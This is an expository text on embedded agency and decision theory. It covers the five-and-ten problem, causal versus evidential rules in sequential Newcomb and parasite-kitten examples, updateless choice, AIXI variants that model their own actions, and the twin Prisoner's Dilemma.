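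An agent needs both processes, joined in a loop, and two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between the state the system anticipates and the state it reaches, which the system uses to correct itself. The external gap is the difference between the system's own dynamics and an observer's model of them. One example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because in its usual surroundings warmth comes before a lack of oxygen. When experimenters reversed this relation, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. An observer's fixed model of the original response would have missed the change.

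Horibe and Suzuki classify several systems in this way:

| System | Internal coarse-graining | Downward causation | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | no | no | no |
| Steam-engine governor | no | yes | no |
| Large language model | yes | yes | no |
| Bacterium | yes | yes | minimally |
| Human | yes | yes | fully |

The language model does not qualify as an agent because its designers set the objective that training optimizes, whereas the bacterium's organization serves to maintain the bacterium. The exclusion depends mostly on this distinction, which concerns where the dynamics came from. Suppose engineers built an exact copy of a bacterium. It would have the same dynamics as the original, but its designers would have specified its organization. If the copy is not an agent, then agency depends on a system's origin as well as its dynamics. If it is an agent, then external design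 does not disqualify a system, and excluding the language model requires a different reason.

Horibe and Suzuki could reply that the test is how a system responds to disturbance. The copy would reorganize itself to survive, while a language model has no comparable organization to maintain. This is a better criterion, but applying it requires deciding which disturbances to try and what counts as the same organization afterwards. Those decisions resemble Abel and colleagues' commitments about adaptation and goals. Horibe and Suzuki also acknowledge that their measures of coarse-graining and downward causation are still external evaluations, and their analysis starts after someone has marked off the bacterium from the water around it. Their proposal gives a reason to prefer frames built from variables that the system's own parts respond to, but it does not yet provide a way to find an agent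 without first choosing a frame.

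## Planning when the agent is part of the world it models

In a decision process, an agent plans by working out what would follow each possible action and picking the best one. Demski and Garrabrant explain why this procedure fails for an agent like Emmy, who is part of the world she is planning for.

### What ordinary planning assumes

Ordinary planning maximizes f(a), where f gives the result of each action a. Alexei's game gives him such a function, but Emmy has none. An outsider can treat the world as a function of Emmy's behaviour by imagining different agents in her place. This requires first separating Emmy from the rest of the world, which Demski and Garrabrant consider most of the work of defining the function. Emmy cannot observe from inside the world how it depends on her.

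Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. A complete model would include a model of Emmy as detailed as Emmy herself. Her size limits her planning, because a policy needs an entry for every possible record and she cannot list them all. It also limits her learning, because a Bayesian agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever if the true world is not among its hypotheses.

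A model inside the world can also change what it describes. If builders look at a map of an unfinished road and then build the road somewhere else, no map they see can be right. An agent that predicts its own behaviour and then reacts to the prediction may likewise be unable to predict correctly.

Finally, Emmy is made of parts that can change, so the agent that carries out her plan is in effect a successor to the one that made it. The earlier agent decides what the successor will be like, but if the successor is more intelligent, the earlier agent cannot predict what it will do. The student whose preferences reverse between m0 and m1 has a mild version of this problem.

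### The five-and-ten problem

The lack of a function from actions to results causes trouble even in a world the agent understands completely. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10.

Suppose the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. To compare the two bills, it also needs the expected result of taking the $5. The usual formula for conditional probability divides by the probability of taking the $5, which is 0. That expected result is therefore undefined, just as it is for actions that never occur in an agent's records.

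An agent that relies on proofs can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The world simply pays out whichever bill the agent takes, so one would expect the search to fail. But with enough time, the agent always takes the $5. The culprit is this statement, called P:

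*If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0.*

The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then one can prove P. The steps are:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. An agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
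4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's own logic can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The agent proves that it would get nothing by taking the $10. This is true, but only vacuously, because the agent does not take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. More time to think does not help, because the agent needs that time to find the proof.

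The problem is partly due to this agent's design, since it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. Another agent might look for short proofs first and act on the first comparison it finds. It would take the $10, because there is a short proof that each bill is worth its face value. But if the world pays the same amounts through a more complicated process, that proof gets longer, while the spurious proof can stay short because it doesn't have to work through the process.

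A natural remedy is to leave the agent slightly uncertain about what it will do, so that no action has probability zero. The agent can then estimate the value of every action, but its estimate for an unlikely action may only reflect what happens when it malfunctions. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would probably fail in other ways too, so the agent expects going right to turn out terribly and keeps going left, whatever lies to the right.

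Another remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at random moments it cannot predict. This teaches it what each bill is worth, but it can mislead an agent whose world contains good judges of character, because random trials show the results of an isolated act and the agent needs to know the results of a policy. Suppose someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can tell what sort of person he is. A single random theft might do him little harm, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but he would not get the job if he were the sort of person who steals.

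### A hidden state behind actions and percepts

Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter study this difference between an act and a policy in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. Their agent acts and receives percepts step by step in a world with a hidden state s, which may influence both the percepts and the agent's actions. This state could be a parasite that alters behaviour, for example, or the contents of a box that someone filled after predicting what the agent would do.

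The agent's model of the world, μ, gives a joint probability to the hidden state and the record. If xᵢ is the record before step i, then

μ(s, a₁e₁…aₙeₙ) = μ(s) · ∏ᵢ μ(aᵢ | s, xᵢ) · μ(eᵢ | s, xᵢ, aᵢ).

In an ordinary decision process, the policy determines the probabilities of actions. Here the factor μ(aᵢ | s, xᵢ) is part of the agent's world model and describes what the agent expects itself to do. An action is then both a means to an end and evidence about the world. For example, looking at cat pictures is a way to procrastinate, but it may also be a sign that the air in the room is bad.

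Any joint distribution can be written as a product like this one. Everitt and colleagues also require the factors to follow the direction of causation. The hidden state can influence every action and percept, and each action and percept can influence everything after it.

They also require the model to be *action-positive*. For every hidden state s and every record x that is possible under s, each action a must satisfy μ(a | s, x) > 0. This prevents the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem. It also makes the model slightly wrong about the agent, because the policy is deterministic but the model gives some probability to actions the policy never takes. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch because they want to study errors in planning, and they assume that the model is accurate in every way that matters to the agent. Action-positivity alone does not guarantee that accuracy, since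 the model used by the agent with the cosmic ray could be action-positive too.

### Three rules

For a single decision, philosophers have two main theories of how an agent should use such a model. *Evidential decision theory* treats the action as evidence about the hidden state:

P(e | a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · P(e | s, a).

*Causal decision theory* leaves the agent's belief about the hidden state alone, because the action does not affect it:

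P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) · P(e | s, a).

The notation do(a) means that something sets the action from outside the model. Mathematically, this means deleting the factor P(a | s), which represents the hidden state's influence on the action.

For sequences of decisions, the agent works backwards as in any decision process, up to a fixed last step m. The value of taking action a after record x is

V(xa) = Σₑ p(e) · [u(e) + V(xae)],

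where u(e) is the utility of percept e and the policy supplies the next action. The theories differ only in the probability p(e) that they give to the next percept:

- *Action-evidential:* μ(e | x, a) = Σₛ μ(s | x, a) · μ(e | s, x, a)
- *Policy-evidential:* μ(e | x, π) = Σₛ μ(s | x, π) · μ(e | s, x, π)
- *Causal:* μ(e | x, do(a)) = Σₛ μ(s | x) · μ(e | s, x, a)

In the second rule, conditioning on π means assuming that every action from now until step m agrees with the policy. Under each rule, the agent adopts a policy that it will still consider best at every later record, which excludes time-inconsistent plans.

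Evidential decision theory has two versions, action-evidential and policy-evidential, because an agent's later actions can carry information that its next action does not. If a parasite makes its hosts fond of kittens, then an agent that plans to ignore any kitten it meets next week may have evidence about its health today. A policy-evidential agent takes that evidence into account now, whereas an action-evidential agent does so only when it is about to ignore a kitten.

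Causal theory does not split. Suppose we fix the agent's whole future policy by intervention instead of only its next action. Each intervention deletes a factor μ(aᵢ | s, xᵢ), and these factors were the only way in which a future action could carry information about s. What remains is

Σₛ μ(s | x) · μ(eₜ | s, x, aₜ) · [sum of the probabilities of all later percepts].

The expression in brackets equals 1 whatever the later actions are, so the formula reduces to the causal rule for a single action.

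Past actions count as evidence under all three rules, because they are part of the record x. A causal agent that has just petted a kitten will therefore raise its estimate of the probability that it has the parasite, even though it ignored this evidence when deciding whether to pet it.

The causal rule also needs information that the probabilities of records do not provide. Merging all the hidden states into one and treating the remaining uncertainty as chance in the percepts does not change the probability of any record. Both evidential rules then give the same values as before, but the causal rule agrees with the action-evidential one. The modeller has to decide what to put in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding this.

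### Newcomb's problem in two steps

Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which the theories disagree. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

In the version of Newcomb's problem that Everitt and colleagues calculate, the hidden state is "full" or "empty", each with probability 0.5, and the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. For an evidential agent, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth $11,000. It would take one box at any error rate below 49.95%. A causal agent keeps its belief that the opaque box is full at 0.5 whichever choice it considers, so one box is worth $500,000 and both are worth $501,000. It takes both at any error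 rate, since this adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains.

One sequential version of Newcomb's problem offers the agent a contract before the predictor acts. Signing costs $300,000, and the agent must pay a further $2,000 if it then takes both boxes. The predictor fills the opaque box for anyone who signs.

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
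| Sign, take both | $699,000 | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Both evidential agents refuse, because they will take one box anyway. The causal agent signs and then takes one box, and it would pay up to $499,000 for the contract. Like the sophisticated student, it buys protection against its own later choice, but its tastes never change. Its earlier and later choices conflict because it can influence the predictor when it signs but not when it picks a box. It also overestimates the payoff from refusing, since by the model's own probabilities, agents that refuse and take both boxes get $11,000 on average.

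In the other sequential version, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing.

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, take one only if it is empty | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Look, take one only if it is full | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
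| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The causal agent takes both boxes and is indifferent to whether it looks. The evidential agents choose not to look, because once an agent has seen what is in the box, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, and it would take both. For the policy-evidential agent, looking and then taking one box ties for the highest value, but the agent would not carry out that plan.

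An agent that looks inside the opaque box will therefore take both boxes, which is worth $501,000 by the action-evidential rule and $11,000 by the policy-evidential rule. If someone were about to open the box, an action-evidential agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid seeing inside, and a policy-evidential agent would pay up to $979,000. The amounts differ because only the policy-evidential agent treats the fact that it would take both boxes as evidence that the opaque box is empty.

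Everitt and colleagues judge the rules by how much an agent ends up with, so they count taking one box as the right answer. Many philosophers disagree. In a 2009 survey, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. Those who favour both argue that the predictor rewards a certain kind of agent, but anyone facing the boxes will get $1,000 more by taking both.

### The parasite and the kitten

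The kitten example favours causal theory. Half of all agents have a parasite that lowers their utility by 10, and petting a kitten adds 1. Infected agents pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. For an evidential agent, petting implies an 80% chance of infection, so its expected utility is 0.8 × (-9) + 0.2 × 1 = -7. Not petting has an expected utility of -2, so the agent leaves the kitten alone. A causal agent puts the chance of infection at 50% whatever it does, so it values petting at -4 and not petting at -5, and it pets the kitten. Petting does not cause the infection, so the evidential agent misses the pleasure without improving its health.

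In the sequential version, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and removes any parasite. If a healthy agent stays away, it always meets a kitten. An infected agent that stays away meets one with probability 0.2 and otherwise falls ill at once. Seeing the doctor is worth -4 under every rule, and the alternatives are:

- The action-evidential agent expects to fall ill at once with probability 0.4. If it meets a kitten and leaves it alone, its chance of being infected is only 1/21. Staying away is worth 0.4 × (-10) + 0.6 × (-10/21) ≈ -4.3, so it sees the doctor.
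- The policy-evidential agent takes its whole plan, no doctor and no petting, as evidence from the start. This lowers the chance of falling ill at once to 10/31. Staying away is worth (10/31) × (-10) + (21/31) × (-10/21) ≈ -3.5, so it does not see the doctor.
- The causal agent would pet a kitten if it met one. Staying away is worth 0.5 × (-10) + 0.6 × 1 = -4.4, so it sees the doctor.

Everitt and colleagues explain the second result by saying that the agent treats its unwillingness to pet a kitten as a sign of health, but their numbers do not quite support this. In their model, an agent that falls ill at once still takes a second action, which has no effect and agrees with the plan half the time. This halves the weight of the records of immediate illness. Without the idle action, the chance of immediate illness would be 20/41, staying away would be worth about -5.1, and the policy-evidential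 agent would see the doctor too.

The problem comes from how the rule conditions on a policy. It keeps every record that does not contradict the policy, so when the policy is to leave kittens alone, it keeps the records of infected agents that never meet a kitten. One could instead condition on what agents in each hidden state *would* do with a kitten. The chance of infection would then be 20%, staying away would be worth -2, and the original explanation would be correct. But this requires comparing agents by what they would do after records that never occur, and the probabilities of complete records do not provide that comparison.

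An agent could also make rain seem less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. Everitt and colleagues answer that most such plans fail the consistency requirement, because the agent would not carry them out if it rained. That answer does not cover idle actions, since an agent has no reason to abandon an improbable plan that does not make it worse off.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer. Their model also omits the connection between an agent's choice and the choice of any copy of it in the world. If the two prisoners, Abelard and Eloise, run the same program on the same information, they must make the same choice, so their choices are not independent in the stit sense. A causal graph does not represent this dependence, because neither run of the program causes the other. For agents that are only similar, Demski and Garrabrant suggest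 that control should decrease as the agents become less similar, but they do not know how to formalize the idea.

### Choosing a policy before seeing anything

The policy-evidential agent judges the rest of its policy in the light of its record so far. *Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, drops the record from that judgement. The agent ranks complete policies using the beliefs it had before its first percept:

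π* = the policy π with the highest V^π(empty record).

After record x, the updateless agent takes the action π*(x). It uses the record only to look up its action in the policy, and never ranks the policies again. This is the limiting case of treating choices as evidence. The action-evidential agent evaluates its next action, the policy-evidential agent evaluates the rest of its policy, and the updateless agent evaluates its whole policy at once.

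In the version of Newcomb's problem with looking, an updateless agent that uses evidential probabilities assigns an expected value of $990,000 to both one-box policies, so it is indifferent to looking. It takes one box whatever it sees, which Everitt and colleagues count as winning.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the idea with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states the probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob's payoffs make it best for him to state what he believes. They play once, and Bob is good at working out how Alice reasons.

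If Alice has a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one, so her expected loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she always loses 25 cents. Before the draw, she would therefore like to commit to hiding her card. After drawing a low card, an agent following any of the three earlier rules would show it, but an updateless Alice hides it without needing a commitment.

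Demski and Garrabrant note that the game is equivalent to *counterfactual mugging*, a problem that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ($10,000 - $100)/2 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after the coin has landed tails.

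Critics object that the agent accepts a loss in a situation it knows is actual for the sake of one it knows did not happen. The objection is stronger in Newcomb's problem with looking. About one time in a hundred, the updateless agent will look into the opaque box, see that it is empty and still take only that box, leaving $1,000 in the other box.

A defender can reply that an agent that refused to pay would do worse on average, because the predictor would expect the refusal. Resolute choice has a similar defence, but the resolute student later benefits in the same history in which she makes the effort. The updateless agent that pays $100 after tails never receives anything in return. Its policy was the best one to have before the toss. That is a good reason for a designer to build such an agent, but a much weaker reason for someone to pay if they never adopted the policy and first hear of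 the game after the coin has landed.

Updateless choice does not resolve all of the earlier disagreement. In the one-step kitten problem, the agent has no percept to ignore, so an updateless agent that uses evidential probabilities still refuses to pet the kitten. Updateless choice is also limited in practice because the agent's earlier self has to foresee every situation that might arise. An agent smaller than its world will have to think of new possibilities as it goes along, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, and its original policy does not cover those possibilities.

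### One decision or a persisting agent

Researchers disagree about whether a theory of embedded agents should start with one decision or with an agent that persists. Those who start with one decision picture the world as a huge circuit, in which an agent is a finite piece that takes in information and computes a single choice. A persisting agent is then a process that produces a series of such pieces. They argue that one can study what an agent does without first explaining how it came to exist, since people recognized that cats pursue goals long before anyone knew about evolution.

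The other side compares an agent to a flow through a fluid. It argues that an agent with limited time to think may not yet have worked out the consequences of what it knows, so a theory can require only that its decisions improve, not that it get a particular one right. This side also objects to decision problems that do not explain how the agent got into its situation. In the kitten problem, for example, if all agents followed the evidential rule, none would pet kittens, so it is unclear where the rates of 80% and 20% would come from.

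Defenders of studying single decisions reply that a guarantee of eventual improvement reveals little about a short-lived animal such as a cat. Their opponents admit this weakness and agree that it can be useful to study a persisting agent at a single moment, so part of the dispute is about what to work on first. The sequential examples do suggest that a theory of single decisions will be incomplete. The two evidential rules are identical when there is only one decision, so someone who studied only such cases would have no reason to choose between them.

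### An agent made only of bits

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) removes almost all separation between an agent and its world. The agent is a string of bits inside the environment, which computes what happens to those bits at each step. The environment can change or erase them, and nothing guarantees that the agent's program or its boundary will last. To measure intelligence, Orseau and Ring imagine a designer who chooses which string to place in the environment at the start. The best string is the one that leads to the highest expected utility.

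All the agent's choices over time thus reduce to one choice by the designer. Demski and Garrabrant object that this designer is extremely intelligent and thinks about reality from outside. The reduction moves the dualism from the agent to the designer, and a real embedded agent cannot choose from outside reality.

The definition also assumes too little to guide a theory of planning. It does not specify what counts as an action or a percept after the first step, or which later bits still belong to the agent. Depending on the environment, the best string may be a program that makes plans or a pattern that sets off a useful chain reaction and immediately disintegrates, which is hardly an agent. Everitt and colleagues' model is less realistic because it assumes that the agent continues to have actions and percepts, but without that assumption it could not yield any rule for what the agent should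 do next.

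## Learning agents that predict their own actions

Everitt and colleagues gave their agent a complete world model, which included the probability of each of its own actions. A learning agent has to learn such a model from its history of actions and percepts. AIXI learns only how percepts depend on actions and does not model the actions themselves. But if the agent is part of the world, the same law produces both its percepts and its actions, so the obvious next step is to learn that law.

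### One prior over whole records

Wyeth and Hutter analyse the most direct version of this idea, which they call *joint AIXI*. Its prior covers every program that could generate a whole record, actions included. If program i has initial weight wᵢ and gives the record x probability νᵢ(x), the mixture gives it

ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · νᵢ(x).

Planning requires the probability of a percept given an action, which the agent gets by conditioning:

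ξ(e | x, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ(xa) · νᵢ(e | x, a), where wᵢ(xa) = wᵢ · νᵢ(xa) / ξ(xa).

The agent then maximizes expected reward as AIXI does, but the weights wᵢ(xa) depend on how well each program predicted the agent's actions, not just its percepts.

Suppose two programs remain, with equal weight. Under the first, the agent goes out with probability 0.9, and going out brings a reward of 1. Under the second, the agent goes out with probability 0.1, and going out brings a reward of 0. Joint AIXI follows the action-evidential rule: when it considers going out, it raises the weight of the first program from 0.5 to 0.9 and so expects a reward of 0.9. Standard AIXI would ignore what the programs imply about its actions and expect 0.5.

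### A world that copies the action

In the simplest environment Wyeth and Hutter consider, the agent picks 0 or 1 at each step and receives that number as its reward. Standard AIXI's mixture gives this environment a fixed positive weight. The probability the mixture assigns to any series of correct percepts is always at least that weight, so the mixture learns the rule whatever the agent does.

Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Its mixture weights programs by how well they predict actions as well as percepts, so a program that predicts every percept correctly can still lose weight to one that predicts the actions better. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some series of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts shrinks to zero as the series gets longer. No program can generate such a series of actions. Their proof uses a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav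 Gavane on sequences in which every second symbol repeats the one before.

*Normalisation* fixes this by dividing each of the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol by their sum, which can be less than 1 because some programs never produce another symbol. If the correct percept has probability 0.6 and the wrong one has 0, the 0.6 becomes 1. The agent then learns to predict any deterministic environment that a program can compute, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the interaction never ends. It follows that in the copying world, the original mixture's missing probability belonged in the long run to programs under which the record ended, not to programs that produced the wrong percept.

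Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. They also describe another mixture that converts each program into an environment before averaging, so only percepts change the weights. This mixture gives every series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that either AIXI's mixture or joint AIXI's gives it. It can therefore learn the copying world without normalisation.

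Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions in both the failure and the repair, because joint AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than anything in its prior, which makes it difficult to prove anything useful about them. Joint AIXI may never produce the harmful series of actions. In the copying world, an agent that always picked 1 would get the highest possible reward, and its record would be easy to learn. The failure therefore does not show that joint AIXI acts badly. The positive result covers predictions for the actions the agent takes but not for those it rejects, so it does not show that the agent acts well.

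### The grain-of-truth problem

Joint AIXI's difficulty is that its prior includes no program that behaves as it does. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called the missing condition a *grain of truth*. If υ is the process that really generates the record and ρ is the agent's mixture, the condition requires a constant C > 0 such that

ρ(x) ≥ C · υ(x) for every record x.

A mixture that gives υ a positive weight satisfies this condition. The agent's predictions about its entire future then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, by a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. The theorem doesn't require the world to be stable, so the world can contain other agents that are still learning.

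The condition is hard to meet when two agents learn about each other. Suppose Ann and Bob, who look after the plant, each have a list of policies that the other might follow. Ann's best policy, given her list, may not be on Bob's list. If Bob adds it, his expectations change and so does his best policy, which may not be on Ann's list. If Ann adds that policy, her best policy changes again. To meet the condition, each agent's list must already contain the policy that is best for the other, given the other's list. AIXI's list of environments does not meet the condition. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment on the list, so the list omits environments that contain a second AIXI.

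Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a solution in 2015 called a *reflective oracle*. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that programs can consult about questions no program can answer. Usually an oracle answers questions only about programs that don't use it, so questions about programs that do use it require a stronger oracle, and so on without end. A reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that use it. Each question has the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?"

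A reflective oracle avoids contradiction when a program queries it about the program's own output, because it may answer at random when the true probability equals the threshold in the query. For example, a program might query whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed. Players in a game of matching pennies resolve a similar circularity by tossing their coins.

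If AIXI's hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle, AIXI can itself be one of those programs, so its prior can include worlds that contain agents like it. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate this *reflective AIXI* ever more closely. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency. They think its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own program.

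### Learning one's own policy

*Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses one mixture to predict percepts and a separate one, its self-model, to predict its own actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming that its self-model will choose all later actions, so it looks for improvements only one step ahead. But the self-model learns from the improved actions and begins to predict further improvements, so the next step improves a plan that is already better. If this continues, the agent comes to act as though it planned over the whole future.

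The learning process can also get stuck. Suppose the student can sign up for a new course every term, always with a good lecturer, and counts all gains in full. Signing up lowers her utility by 1, and attending raises it by 4. If her self-model predicts that she would attend with probability q, the expected utility of signing up is 4q - 1. When q is 0.5, this is 1, so she signs up. She then attends, because attending gives her 4 and skipping gives her 0. As her self-model is updated, q rises towards 1 and the expected utility of signing up rises towards 3. When q is 0.2, the expected utility is -0.2, so she declines every term. She never finds out that she would have attended, and has no reason to revise q.

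Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under several assumptions. One is that the self-model includes Self-AIXI's actual policy among its hypotheses, which reflective oracles can ensure. Another, the *sensibly off-policy* condition, limits how much more the agent could lose by trusting its self-model after an unusual action than after one it expects to take. This excludes cases like the student's second one. With q at 0.2, the student's potential loss that term is 3.2 after signing up and 0 after declining. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, AIXI-style mixtures over all programs do not meet this condition, so the convergence proof does not cover the universal case that motivated it.

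Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about its own policy separate from its beliefs about the world. It learns about its policy from its actions and about the world from its percepts, so it can learn what sort of agent it is without learning anything about other agents of the same sort.

### Beliefs about universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes *embedded Bayesian agents*, which have a single set of beliefs. Each hypothesis is a *universe* λ, which combines a policy with an environment and assigns probabilities to the next action and the next percept. The agent's mixture ρ weights these universes, and the agent updates the weights after every action and percept.

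To plan, the agent takes ρ(e | x, a) as its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

π* = the policy π that maximizes E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where π supplies the actions and ρ(e | x, a) supplies the percepts. This is again the action-evidential rule. The paper prefers it to the causal rule partly because it makes new forms of cooperation possible, and partly because today's large AI models also estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. The rule requires ρ to give every record and every action some positive probability, which the paper calls a *grain of uncertainty*.

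| Agent | Do its actions count as evidence about the world? | Can its prior include agents like itself? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | no | no |
| Joint AIXI | yes | no |
| Reflective AIXI | no | yes |
| Self-AIXI | no | yes, with a suitable oracle |
| Embedded Bayesian agent | yes | yes, with a suitable oracle |

An agent's actions can be evidence about the world if its prior links policies to environments. For a universe with policy π and environment ν, the paper measures this link by the *degree of functional similarity*:

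S = log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ].

Suppose an agent thinks that it either always cooperates or always defects, with equal probability, and thinks the same about another agent. It assigns probability 0.5 to the two being copies, and otherwise treats them as independent. The universe in which both cooperate then has weight 0.375, compared with 0.25 if the two were certainly independent. The degree of similarity for this universe is log₂(1.5), or about 0.58 bits. A universe in which only one of them cooperates has weight 0.125 and a similarity of -1 bit. If the agent sees itself cooperate, its probability that the other cooperates rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

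Linked beliefs can speed up learning. The agent's total prediction error, suitably measured, is at most -log w(λ) if λ is the true universe. In the example, the links lower this limit from 2 bits to 1.4 if both agents cooperate, but raise it to 3 if they act differently. On average over universes drawn from the agent's own prior, an agent with linked beliefs predicts at least as well as one that drops the links. This is reassuring only if the prior is reasonable. The similarity measure counts links of any kind, so an agent convinced that others always do the opposite of what it does would be rated highly "similar" to them.

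The paper argues that real similarity between agents is to be expected because they often have a common origin, as two copies of an AI model do, or arrive at the same solution to the same task. It also argues that a prior that favours short programs favours universes with copies, because describing a universe with two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing one with two different agents of the same complexity. The paper proves that a universal prior of this kind always links policies and environments to some degree.

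### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

An agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once against an exact copy of itself, and knows that it is a copy. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The causal argument for defecting is that the agent's choice has no effect on the twin's. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 - p) = 1 + 2p, so defecting is better by 1 whatever p is.

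An embedded Bayesian agent lets the probability that its twin cooperates depend on its own action. If that probability is c when the agent cooperates and d when it defects, then cooperating is worth 2c and defecting is worth 1 + 2d. The agent cooperates if c - d is more than one half. For an exact copy, c is 1 and d is 0, so cooperating is worth 2, defecting is worth 1, and the agent cooperates. For the agent that was only half convinced it faced a copy, c is 0.75 and d is 0.25, so both actions are worth 1.5.

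Twins that share a deterministic program cannot choose independently, so no possible history leads to the payoffs 3 and 0. The causal argument compares 3 with 2 and 1 with 0, so each comparison includes a payoff the agent could never get. A defender of the argument can reply that this is true of every decision, since an agent that is going to cooperate will never get 1 either and still has to consider what would happen if it defected. But twins with another program could both have defected and got 1, while no deterministic program shared by both twins leads to 3. Newcomb's problem involves the same disagreement about whether that difference should matter to an agent that already has its program.

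The paper also considers agents that don't know they are copies and have to learn it. They play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each starts with probability α that the other has the same policy. Otherwise, it expects the other's policy to be an independent draw from a prior over deterministic policies. Write m for the probability that a policy from this prior would defect in every round so far against someone who also defects. After any number of rounds of mutual defection, the probability that they are copies is

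α / (α + (1 - α)m).

The agents start to cooperate when the probability that they are copies exceeds one half. Suppose a tenth of the prior belongs to policies that would defect forever, and half of the other remaining policies stop defecting in each round. Then m starts at 1 and falls to 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125 over the first three rounds. With α = 0.2, the probability of being copies starts at 0.20 and rises to 0.31, 0.43 and 0.54, so both agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from the fourth onwards. With α = 0.05, they defect forever, because m never falls below 0.1 and the probability therefore stays below 0.35.

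Two identical agents thus end up with either 2 or 1 per round, depending on the prior probability they gave to being copies. The risk to the more trusting agent is limited in this example. If the other agent is not a copy and defects in the fourth round, the trusting agent gets 0 instead of 1 in that round. The mismatch permanently rules out the hypothesis that their policies are identical, so the trusting agent goes back to defecting.

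### Equilibrium among similar agents

Mutual cooperation between twins is not a Nash equilibrium, because either would gain by defecting if the other's choice stayed the same. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* introduces the *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which

- each agent's policy is the best one by its own mixture ρ, with actions treated as evidence;
- each agent's ρ gives the records that the agents really produce their true probabilities.

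The second condition does not constrain beliefs about actions the agents never take, so the definition derives those beliefs from a series of mixtures that give such actions a small, shrinking probability. For the twins, the mixtures could give mutual cooperation probability 1 - ε and mutual defection probability ε. As ε shrinks, the agent remains certain that if it defected, the twin would too, so cooperating is best. If the mixtures instead gave probability ε to the agent defecting while the twin cooperates, the limit would predict the same observed behaviour, but the agent would expect 3 from defecting and would not cooperate. The equilibrium therefore depends on beliefs that the records cannot test, because they concern actions that never happen.

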